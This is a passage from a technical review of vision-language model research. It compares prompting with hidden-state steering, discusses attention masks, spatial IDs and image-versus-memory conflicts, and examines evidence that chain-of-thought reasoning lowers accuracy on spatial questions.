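| Gemma-3-27B | NaturalBench | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| | Winoground | 21.3 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 31.8 |
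| | POPE | 84.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.4 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the extra copy of the question before the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions to pictures when the captions use the same words in a different order. On the other three tests, it made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Gemma-3-27B gained a few points on two of three tests. Some of these gains could come simply from repeating the question, which has helped text-only models in some studies. Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the repeated question than with the normal layout.

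Repeating the image as well worked better, especially on Winoground. Under a causal mask, a patch in the first copy can't attend to the patches after it, but every patch in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) similarly argues that causal attention conflicts with the way the encoder has already combined information across the image. The causal mask can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because Gemma gained 11 points even though its visual tokens already attend to each other in both directions.

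Giving the visual tokens of existing VLMs access to the question therefore helps only a little, and not consistently. Both teams moved the question itself, and neither tested a reminder about positions or counting. Such a reminder contains less information than the question, so there is little reason to expect it to help more.

### Encoders that receive the text

These VLMs mostly learned from inputs with the image first, so they may never have learned to use a question that comes before it. A model trained to let text guide its vision could benefit more.

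Ruthardt and colleagues built an encoder of this kind, called SteerViT. They took DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images alone, and added attention layers to every other block so that each patch can draw on the words of a prompt:

$$Z' = Z + \tanh(g)\,\mathrm{Attn}(Z, H)$$

Here $Z$ contains the patch vectors, $H$ contains the word vectors, and $g$ is a learned number for each added layer. Because $g$ starts at zero, the encoder initially behaves exactly like DINOv2. Training then adjusts only the roughly 21 million new parameters to mark the patches that a phrase such as "the cute dog in the center" refers to.

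To test it, Ruthardt and colleagues added small objects to photographs of six scenes. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the system had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among kitchens containing other objects. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time, since its vectors mostly represent the kitchen. SteerViT, prompted with the object's description, reached 96.0%, and naming the wrong object cut its score by 48 points. So text can greatly change what an encoder represents if the encoder can take text as input.

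In the same test, Ruthardt and colleagues also prompted VLMs with ordinary encoders, giving each one the object's description and taking a summary vector from its last token. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 64.9% and InternVL3-2B 76.0%, so a prompt can direct a VLM towards a particular object even though the encoder never receives the prompt. InternVL3-1B scored only 47.0%, and naming the wrong object lowered its score by just 7.6 points.

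Finding similar pictures tests an encoder's vectors but doesn't measure how well a VLM answers questions. Comparing a VLM that uses SteerViT as its encoder with the same VLM using plain DINOv2 would show whether prompts about positions or numbers start to raise accuracy. Some other encoders take text as input, including one called TIE that receives the user's query inside a VLM, but TIE is designed to reduce the number of visual tokens needed for reading documents.

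### The masks in the steering experiment

Gan and colleagues' three models can also be used to test this view. Both PaliGemma 2 models use a prefix mask, which lets visual tokens attend to the prompt, while Idefics3 uses a causal mask, which doesn't. If the mask made prompts fail, prompts should work better in PaliGemma 2, and steering should outperform prompting by the most in Idefics3.

| Model | Can visual tokens draw on the prompt? | Average gain from prompting | Average gain from mean shift | Lead of mean shift without CLEVR |
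|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Yes | −0.1 | +7.3 | 6.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Yes | +1.2 | +5.5 | 2.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | No | +2.0 | +9.9 | 2.7 |

These are averages in percentage points over the five new datasets. Prompting did slightly better in Idefics3, where the visual tokens have no access to the prompt. Mean shift's lead is largest in Idefics3 only because of an odd 34-point gain on CLEVR. Without that dataset, its lead there is the smallest of the three.

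Gan and colleagues' choice of tokens to steer provides a more direct test. If steering works by changing what a prompt can't reach, then adding the vector to the visual tokens should matter most. For mean shift on CV-Bench's spatial questions, it didn't:

| Model | Text tokens only | Visual tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
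| Idefics3-8B | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |

(Gan and colleagues' discussion attributes the 7.3-point gain on PaliGemma2-3B to steering both kinds of token, but their detailed results list it under text tokens alone.)

Idefics3 is the most informative case because its causal mask prevents a vector added to the text tokens from spreading to the visual tokens, except through any steered formatting tokens that come before or inside the picture. In PaliGemma 2, the vector can spread to the visual tokens in later layers. Steering the text tokens in Idefics3 still raised accuracy by 6.7 points, or ten questions out of 150, while the written prompt raised it by 2.0. Steering did better even though both methods acted after the model had computed the visual tokens.

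Abhinandan and colleagues' blocking test suggests how this could happen. When the question comes last, the answer position doesn't need direct access to the image, presumably because the question's tokens already contain the visual information it needs. Steering those tokens would then alter that information after it has reached them.

On counting questions, mean shift gained more when added to the visual tokens (an average of 1.8 points) than to the text tokens (0.7), but with 150 questions per model, that difference is far too small to rely on. Even on the spatial questions, the results show that steering text tokens can be enough, but not that it works better than steering visual tokens. The two options differ by only five questions in Idefics3.

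These comparisons rule out the strictest version of the view, because prompts can fail even when the visual tokens have access to them, and steering can succeed without changing the visual tokens. The comparisons don't show whether prompts would work better with an encoder that receives text, because none of the three models has one. They also don't show that the mask has no effect, since three models are very few and PaliGemma 2 differs from Idefics3 in other ways, most obviously in not being instruction-tuned. A prefix mask could make prompts more effective while PaliGemma 2's unfamiliarity with such instructions cancels the benefit.

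Separating these effects would require two models that differ only in the mask, like the versions of the first PaliGemma that Beyer and colleagues compared. If both models received the same instruction tuning, running Gan and colleagues' thirty prompts on them would show whether the prefix mask's advantage extends to prompting.

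## The view that visual information is present but does not reach the answer

A VLM could also hold the right visual information but answer wrongly because later steps don't use it. The main weakness of blaming the encoder is that steering can't restore details the encoder has lost. This view avoids that problem because the details are still there. If the cup's position is in the hidden states but has too little effect on the answer, reminding the model to pay attention to positions adds nothing that was missing, but editing the hidden states could help by giving the position more influence.

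### Encoders that outperform the VLMs built on them

Early evidence for this view came from *Vision language models are blind* (2024), in which VLMs did badly on very simple drawings, including pairs of circles and crossing lines. Linear probes on the encoders of two small VLMs solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made a similar comparison on harder tasks. They used VLMs that connect one of four frozen encoders to Vicuna, a text-only language model, so each encoder is the same inside the VLM as on its own. In one task, the first picture has a dot on a body part, such as an animal's left leg, and the second has four dots labeled A to D, one of which is on the matching body part. For the direct readout, Fu and colleagues picked the dot whose encoder vector was most similar to the first dot's. They gave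 the VLM the same pictures with a multiple-choice question, then asked the question again with a blank image.

These are averages over the four encoders, in percent:

| Task | Direct readout of the encoder | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching body parts | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Matching points in two views of one scene | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Which object is closer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
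| Matching parts with the same use | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Matching art styles | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Finding the odd object out | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

On four of the six tasks, adding the picture raised the VLM's score by less than one point or lowered it. The direct readout also kept working on the visual tokens in the projector and through nearly all of the backbone, so the information was still present at those stages.

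The readout has a big advantage, though. Its software is given the dots' locations and programmed to compare them, while the VLM has to find the labels, work out the comparison and connect the best match to a letter. For the depth task, Fu and colleagues also trained a separate network on another dataset. Their results show that the encoder's vectors contain enough information to solve these tasks, but not that the backbone was close to answering correctly.

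They also tested a stronger kind of prompt, placing one, five or ten extra vectors before the question and training them on 1,000 examples with correct answers. The trained vectors don't have to match real words, so a short written reminder should rarely do better. Even so, accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that short prompts can't fix such errors, at least when the model has to answer immediately, and it is stronger evidence than the results from Gan and colleagues' thirty reminders. On most tasks, finetuning the backbone helped more than finetuning the same number of parameters in the encoder or projector.

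More recent models have the same problem. *Sophon* (2026) reports that open VLMs without task-specific training score 35% to 55% on its spatial questions, although probes can read the relevant information throughout the encoder and backbone.

However, a successful probe can mean very little. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tests how well VLMs judge the slant of a textured surface. A probe could recover the slant almost perfectly after the encoder's first layer ($R^2 = 0.992$, where 1 is perfect), because the texture reveals it after minimal processing. A probe can therefore detect information long before the model has done most of the processing needed to use it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the information and checking whether the answer changes too.

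### Spatial IDs attach positions to words

To decide whether a dog is to the left of a cat, a VLM has to connect each word with a place in the picture. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the backbone copies each object's position into the hidden state of the word that names it. Later layers can then compare "dog" and "cat" much as they would in a text question. Kang and colleagues call the part of the hidden state that carries the position a spatial ID.

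One experiment traced how the positions of objects in a picture reach a model's answer. It ran the model on a picture and on its mirror image, with the same question each time, then replaced some of the hidden states from the original picture with those from the mirror image. Replacing the hidden states of the visual tokens changed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in early layers, while replacing those of the text tokens changed it in later layers. Replacing only those of the object words had this effect in a narrow band of middle layers, so information about position seems to pass through those words before it reaches the answer.

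They extracted the IDs by placing computer-generated objects in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h(o_n;\, i,j) - \bar h(o_n)\right]$$

Here $h(o_n; i,j)$ is the hidden state of the word for object $n$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $\bar h(o_n)$ is its average over all 16 cells. Subtracting this average removes most of the word's meaning, such as "dog". Averaging the differences over $N$ objects then leaves their shared position information.

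Kang and colleagues tested 11 VLMs by adding the ID for one side of the picture to an object word and subtracting the ID for the other side. This reversed the preferred answer in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high rate for random vectors shows that edits this large disrupt the models a good deal whatever their direction, but the ID edits clearly had a larger effect.

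This helps explain why Gan and colleagues could raise accuracy by steering only the text tokens. The position may already be in the object words, where a vector can act on it. The hidden state for the word "left" also lies closer to the IDs for the left side of the picture, so text and images share some directions. But Gan and colleagues averaged over words such as "left", "on" and "under", which would cancel much of the information about any particular position. Their vector would have to strengthen position information in general, which Kang and colleagues didn't test.

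One result from Kang and colleagues goes against the view that the right information is present but unused. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama VLM, wrong answers tended to come with wrong spatial IDs. The later layers were using the positions in the object words, but those positions were wrong. After blurring different parts of the pictures, Kang and colleagues suspected that the errors came from the encoder in LLaVA and from the transfer of information from visual tokens to words in Llama. Only the Llama case fits the view, and the failure there would occur midway through processing, well before the model chooses an answer.

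Penalizing wrong spatial IDs during training seems to help. Kang and colleagues finetuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 VLM with this penalty, and its accuracy on left-right and similar questions rose from 77% to 91%. Without the penalty, the same number of training steps raised it to 85%.

### When the picture contradicts memory

The view is easier to test when a picture contradicts common knowledge, because researchers can tell which source a wrong answer came from. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited photographs to show things like blue strawberries and asked three VLMs either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?"

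With a blue strawberry, LLaVA-Next answered 81.7% of the "this" questions correctly but only 37.9% of the "most" questions, compared with 84.2% of the "most" questions when the strawberry was red. So the model often answered from the picture when it should have answered from memory. *Seeing or Knowing?* found mostly the opposite failure. Golovanevsky and colleagues' result also shows that a single word in a prompt can matter. At most 18.3% of the "this" answers could have come from memory, so changing "this" to "most" must have changed at least about 20% of the answers.

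They compared the two answers across the layers by converting each layer's hidden state into word scores, as if it were the last layer. The answer from memory usually scored higher at first, and the answer from the picture overtook it in the middle or late layers, sometimes after the two had switched places several times.

Subtracting the average hidden state for the "most" question from the average for the "this" question gives a steering vector. Adding it over several layers switched the answer from memory to the picture in 92.5% of color cases and 74.6% of size cases. The reverse vector switched the answer from the picture to memory in only about 53% and 42%. In LLaVA-Next, the vector also shifted attention towards the visual tokens far more than changing the wording did. Because the vector comes from the prompts, steering here exaggerates an effect that prompting already has. The switches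 are evidence of control rather than better accuracy, since whether the picture or memory is right depends on the question.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of picture to look for the cause of the errors. They compared the hidden states for a blue banana with those for a yellow one in ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The difference was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue", with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in every model. Linear probes could also read the color about equally well in both cases. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the errors occur because the models answer from memory even though they have encoded the color.

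The equal encoding is good evidence, but two of the paper's other arguments add less. The final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" correlates with how often a model succeeds (0.847 across seven models), but this is nearly true by definition because the model outputs whichever word scores highest. Replacing the hidden states for the blue banana with those for the yellow one switched 60% to 84% of answers to the usual color. This shows that the answer depends on those states, mostly those of the visual tokens, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" with the blue banana's states in place.

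Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three models using the average difference between hidden states for unusual and ordinary pictures, and also using a version based on SAE features. The best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, from 83.6% to 87.4%, where steering corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 wrong. They tried five layers per model and report the best, apparently chosen on the same questions used to measure the gains, so the true gains are probably a little smaller.

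The layer where steering worked best also fits poorly with their explanation. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 and gained at most 0.3 points at layer 26, where the answer based on the image typically becomes stronger than the one from memory. They argue that an edit has to come before the decision forms. But an edit at layer 3 may correct errors simply by strengthening the visual signal, in which case the strength of that signal matters after all.

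Other studies support parts of this view. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy in four model families by using attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant part of the picture and then highlighting it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined counting errors in which models gave the familiar number, such as four legs for an animal pictured with five. In 49.8% of these errors in a 3B Qwen model and 62.5% in a 7B one, a probe could clearly detect the correct count in the middle layers before the familiar number became dominant. In the remaining errors, the correct count may never have formed.

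### How the prompt changes the effect of position

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied when spatial IDs affect the answer and whether the prompt makes a difference. They asked ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quarter of a picture contains an object, with four options labeled A to D. Their method, direction patching, edits the hidden state of the object word:

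$$h' = h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}})$$

$C_{\text{source}}$ is the average hidden state of object words when the object is in the correct quarter, and $C_{\text{target}}$ is the average for another quarter. Wang and Xu set $\alpha$ to 5 in most tests. For a cup at the top left, the edit might push the word "cup" towards the typical hidden state for an object at the bottom right.

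An edit succeeded if the target letter had the highest score immediately after the prompt. The effect size is the edit's success rate minus the success rate of a random vector of the same length. Patching an unrelated word or using the wrong spatial direction had almost no effect, and using a blank image removed most of the effect.

When the prompt asked for only the letter, the effect was close to zero in the first layers and peaked around the middle, at 15.6 points at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.9 points at layer 32 of 64 in the 32B version. Wang and Xu conclude that positions are available early but affect the answer only later. The "only later" part is less well supported, because on another set of pictures the effect was already about 8 points at layer 4 in all four models for which they give full results. They took the early availability from Kang and colleagues' work and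 did not test it separately.

The prompt made a much bigger difference. One version ended with "Let's think step by step." Another told the model to "describe where you see the object" and then answer with only the letter. The table gives the effect of direction patching in percentage points, at the layer where it was largest for the "describe" prompt. The last two columns give accuracy without patching, in percent.

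| Model | Effect, letter only | Effect, step by step | Effect, describe where | Accuracy, letter only | Accuracy, describe where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
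| InternVL3-14B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 57.5 |

With the "step by step" prompt, the effect was at most 0.6 points at any layer in eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where most of the effect remained, and InternVL2.5-8B, where 4.2 points remained at the best layer. With the "describe where" prompt, the effect was positive in all ten models. For questions about color, Wang and Xu compared only the letter-only and "step by step" prompts, and "step by step" removed the effect in every model.

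Wang and Xu take this to mean that abstract reasoning blocks visual information from reaching the answer, while visual description does not. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation in how they measured it. After "Let's think step by step", the next word is normally the start of an explanation, so the scores for A to D at that point may not reflect the eventual answer. The "describe" prompt, by contrast, explicitly asks for only the letter at the end.

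To test whether poor timing explained the result, the measurement was repeated just before three models wrote their answer letter. The edit raised the target letter's score in all three. In LLaVA-OneVision, the target letter scored highest 12.5 percentage points more often than with a random vector, close to the letter-only result. In the other two models, the edit still rarely changed which letter scored highest. Poor timing therefore explains much of the result in LLaVA-OneVision but apparently not in every model.

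Position information can also reach the answer by another route. When Wang and Xu patched the last token of the prompt instead of the object word, the effect in InternVL3-8B returned in deeper layers. On the second set of pictures with "step by step", patching the object word had done nothing, but the effect of patching the last token reached 14.8 points. The Gemma models and Janus mostly lacked this route.

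In InternVL3-8B, Wang and Xu traced part of the suppression to a single attention head. Disabling it raised the effect under the "step by step" prompt by 6.3 points and barely changed the letter-only result. However, the effect in this test was 9.5 points before they disabled the head, but zero in their main results for the same model and prompt. They found no comparable head in LLaVA-OneVision.

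Changes in the scores for the next word are also not changes in accuracy. When Wang and Xu let the models write full replies, patching towards a wrong quarter lowered letter-only accuracy by about 9 to 21 points in nine models. It also lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points under "step by step" in three models whose immediate effect had been about zero. Janus showed the reverse. Its 40-point effect under "describe where" was the largest in the table, yet patching changed its final accuracy by only 2.8 points, and upwards. (Wang and Xu call that effect a nearly sixfold increase over letter-only prompting, but they compare the two at a layer where the letter-only effect is weak. At its own best layer, it was 32.5 points.)

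### Wording can matter even when reminders don't help

The accuracy columns matter most for comparing prompting with steering. Asking models to describe where the object is, rather than give only the letter, changed their accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, and each score is based on only 120 questions. Keeping open the route from visual information to the answer did not noticeably improve accuracy.

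Gan and colleagues' spatial reminders came with an instruction to give only the letter. In that format, the position information in the object words already affects the answer, so the reminders could not have helped by enabling it to do so. Wang and Xu also tried a shorter prompt, in which they told the model to note the object's position "relative to the center", wording close to Gan and colleagues'. Compared with the plain letter-only prompt, it strengthened the effect of patching in five models and weakened it in five.

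So this view can explain why reminders fail without implying that prompting in general fails in VLMs. Changing "this" to "most" changes which source the answer comes from, and asking for steps changes how information about position reaches the answer. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the format of the answer choices, such as color names or pixel coordinates, can also hide an ability a model has. On photographs, the less suitable format lowered Gemini's score by 11.1 points.

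A second prompt can also help if it is given when the model has probably made a mistake. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained a detector to predict from a VLM's hidden states when it had miscounted, and prompted the model again only in those cases. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points without changing the model's weights. The detector was trained using correct counts, so the second prompt depends on information that an ordinary reminder lacks. Selective prompting also preserves the answers that the detector classifies as correct, whereas a reminder added to every question can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

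## The view that written reasoning takes the place of the image

Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for written reasoning before an answer, help text-only models with mathematics far more than Gan and colleagues' short reminders do, but they often lower accuracy on spatial questions about pictures. This may be because the model relies on its own sentences instead of the image. Once it has written that the cup is to the left of the plate, it would answer from that sentence, even if the picture shows the cup on the right.

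Written reasoning can't explain why the reminders failed, because Gan and colleagues told their models to reply with only a letter or a number, so the models wrote no reasoning that could take the place of the image. The view is still relevant to whether a more elaborate prompt would have closed the gap with steering.

### What written steps do for text-only models

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. In their own tests on MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

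They found that the written steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write down 340 and 68 and then use both numbers in the addition. A question like "Is the cup left of the plate?" has no such intermediate results. The model has to read one fact off the picture, and writing that fact down doesn't make it easier to read. So even the text-only evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain on simple spatial questions, though it doesn't predict a loss.

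### Small average losses and some large swings

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that chain-of-thought lowers accuracy. The average drop was about 3 points across seventeen models and thirteen spatial benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. It lost nearly 8 points on CV-Bench's depth and distance questions but only 1.3 on CV-Bench's spatial relations and counting questions, and it gained 1.7 on 3DSRBench.

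Eight of the seventeen models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained further to reason. Seven scored lower than the original model did when it answered directly. When Kancheti and colleagues told these eight not to reason, six improved by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, so "degrades" is a strong word for most of these differences. One got slightly worse, and GThinker fell by 23 points because it produced malformed output.

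In five GPT models the effects were smaller still and went both ways:

| Model | Without chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | 60.6 |

Kancheti and colleagues suggest that the GPT models avoid the harm by writing less. GPT-5-mini's reasoning was about 350 characters long, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But GPT-5 models can also reason in text the user doesn't see, so the visible text may not be all of their reasoning, with or without the prompt.

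Results on medical images are more consistent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared the two kinds of prompt in seven models on five sets of medical questions. Chain-of-thought scored lower in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. It lowered Gemini-3-Flash's average score from 72.1% to 67.0%, so closed models can be affected too. But they also found that chain-of-thought helped Qwen3-VL on general benchmarks, including CV-Bench and BLINK, which Gan and colleagues also used. Their explanation is that medical images are hard to read and that reasoning builds on the early misreadings. In line with this, the loss nearly disappeared in Qwen3-VL-8B when they added an expert-level description of the scan to the prompt.

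The type of question can matter as much as the type of image. Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ActionLens*, asked multiple-choice questions about people in film clips. Their gaze questions ask which of two highlighted people is watching someone. Their interaction questions ask who is talking, who is listening and what else each of them is doing. They compared a direct prompt with "step by step" and with a prompt to make a plan and then carry it out. These are the accuracies in percent, with 250 questions of each type:

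| Model | Prompt | Gaze | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Direct | 33.6 | 66.8 |
| | Step by step | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| | Plan first | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 39.6 | 76.4 |
| | Step by step | 44.4 | 60.8 |
| | Plan first | 46.0 | 39.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Direct | 23.6 | 46.8 |
| | Step by step | 25.2 | 50.0 |
| | Plan first | 34.0 | 50.0 |

Reasoning improved scores on gaze questions in all three models, though they started close to the 25% expected from guessing. On interaction questions, Qwen3.5-27B got 92 fewer right out of 250 when it planned first, while InternVL3.5-4B improved slightly. Faure and colleagues report that every reply contained an option letter, but they capped the reasoning at 512 tokens, so some of those letters may have come from unfinished replies. An interaction question also requires the model to keep two people, two roles and two actions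 matched up, which gives it more chances to mix them up in its written reasoning.

### Describing a picture that isn't there

Kancheti and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes models invent visual details by replacing every picture with a plain grey one and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly and 43.4% of the time with chain-of-thought. The models trained to reason chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one of these models said the cave entrance was at the bottom of the grey image and gave coordinates for it.

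This striking failure is mainly a failure to decline to answer. On the version of the test without the extra option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% with chain-of-thought and 38.6% without, both about chance. The test shows that a model will fill a gap in the picture with plausible text, but it would take a different experiment to show whether text also overrides a real picture.

### Ruling out length and forgetting

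Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, ran that experiment in a study of 15 open VLMs, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and six closed ones. Each question, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front, has two possible answers. To get a direct answer, Zhang appended "Answer: (" to the question and took the more probable option letter. For chain-of-thought, the model first wrote up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step," and Zhang read off the letter in the same way.

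On a pool of 2,850 questions, chain-of-thought significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it by 2.5 points in InternVL3.5-8B. Part of this effect comes from one artificial set of drawings in which the front shape is always larger, so a model can infer the answer from size. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

There are duller explanations than displacement. Any long stretch of text before the answer might disturb the model, or the picture might fade from its attention as the text grows. Zhang tested both:

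| What comes before the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.3 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Neutral text as long as the reasoning | 79.8 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| The model's reasoning | 71.5 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| The reasoning, then the image again | 72.0 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| The reasoning, then the image and question again | 72.9 | 86.0 | 87.6 |

Neutral text made almost no difference when the model's turn ended before the answer began. When the answer came in the same turn, the text lowered one model's score by 9.3 points because it shifted the model's preference between the answer letters. Showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points in any model, so the loss must come from what the models write. But these rationales are short, and forgetting the image could still matter in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

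### First, the model writes something false

Zhang divides the damage into three stages, and in the first the model describes the picture wrongly.

When they answer directly, many of the models tend to pick the lower shape as the closer one, since lower things in a photograph are often closer to the camera. Four of the seven smaller models did this in 85% to 96% of cases, even on drawings where it is right only half the time. Writing out their reasoning weakened this shortcut in all 13 models that Zhang tested for it. This helped some models that had been relying on the shortcut, such as InternVL3-8B, which gained 4.8 points. But Qwen3-VL-32B, which already used the overlap to identify the front shape and got 96.3% right when answering directly, lost 6 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

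Across the drawings and the seven smaller models, chain-of-thought turned 3,014 right answers wrong and 2,502 wrong answers right. More than a quarter of the roughly 19,800 answers changed, but the gains offset most of the losses, leaving a net loss of 512 answers, or 2.6 points.

In 56.6% of the 3,014 losses, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. Zhang also checked the model's preferred answer after each sentence to find the one where it turned wrong and stayed wrong. In one example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of the right option fell from 0.85 to zero in a single sentence. On the drawings where the front shape is larger, 88% of these turning-point sentences contradicted the picture, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from rationales that ended correctly. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra. In a small check, they agreed with Zhang's own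 reading on 23 of 24 sentences.

The right information was often still present. In three models, a linear probe could read the true order of the shapes with 88% to 93% accuracy at the word where the model stated the relation. But steering along the probe's direction did not improve accuracy overall.

### Then the answer follows the text

The central test swaps the picture while keeping the text. Zhang took 151 photographs from CV-Bench with a left-or-right question and mirrored each one, which reverses the correct answer. The effect of the image is

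$$E = P(\text{answer} = a \mid \text{original}) - P(\text{answer} = a \mid \text{mirrored})$$

where $a$ is the correct answer for the original photograph. A model that always goes by the picture scores 100 points, and one that ignores it scores 0.

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, it gave the answer $a$ for 138 of the 151 original photographs and for 8 of the mirrored versions, where $a$ is no longer correct. The difference is 130 photographs out of 151, so $E$ is 86.1 points.

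Zhang then had the model write its reasoning about the original, removed the concluding sentence, and presented the same text with either the original or the mirrored photograph. Now the difference was 2 photographs out of 151, or 1.3 points. Averaged over seven models, the effect fell from 69.6 points to 3.4, about a twentieth of its former size. Two other sets of pictures gave similar results:

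| Pictures | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, own text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Two objects pasted onto a photograph, overlap reversed | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Drawn shapes, overlap reversed | 31.0 | 4.9 |

In 125 cases, the text about the original photograph was already false, and the models never corrected it, even when they were given the photograph.

The size of the drop depends somewhat on what counts as the conclusion. Under a stricter rule that also removed conclusions from the middle of the text, the image effect for Qwen3-VL-32B on the drawn shapes rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points, still far below the 92.8 points for its direct answers.

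As Zhang points out, a coherent reasoner should follow its own text, so ignoring the swapped image isn't an error in itself. In normal use, the text describes the image the model was given. But the test shows that after a model has written its reasoning, the image affects the answer almost entirely through that text, so mistakes in the text go uncorrected. This also helps explain a result in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that seems to conflict with Zhang's, where removing the image lowered accuracy more with chain-of-thought than without. In that test, the model wrote new reasoning without an image to base it on, whereas Zhang kept reasoning that the model had based on a real image.

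It fits Wang and Xu's finding, too, that "step by step" prompts mostly stopped their edits to object words from changing the next-word prediction.

### Finally, the model misreads its own sentence

In another 23.8% of the losses, the model wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong answer. Typically, the model writes "F is in front of K" and then answers no to "Is K behind F?" After writing a true relation, the model answered 29.5% of such reversed questions incorrectly, but only 2.4% of questions that repeated the relation as written. The model's own text contains everything it needs to answer, so the image plays no part in this mistake.

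In the remaining fifth of the losses, the text stated no clear relation at all.

The first and last stages can pull in opposite directions, and Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy separates them:

$$\text{change} = (W - D) + \big[(1 - a_F)(1 - W) - (1 - a_T)\,W\big]$$

Here $W$ is the share of written relations that are true, and $D$ is the accuracy of direct answers to the same questions. When the written relation is true, $a_T$ is the share of answers that agree with it, and when it is false, $a_F$ is the share that agree. The bracketed term adds answers that are right despite a false relation and subtracts those that are wrong despite a true one.

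Molmo-7B-D shows why the separation is useful. On one set of drawings, 93.0% of its written relations were true, compared with 88.1% of its direct answers, so writing improved its description of the picture by about 5 points. But its answers agreed with only 79% of the true relations and 71% of the false ones:

$$0.29 \times 0.07 - 0.21 \times 0.93 \approx -0.175$$

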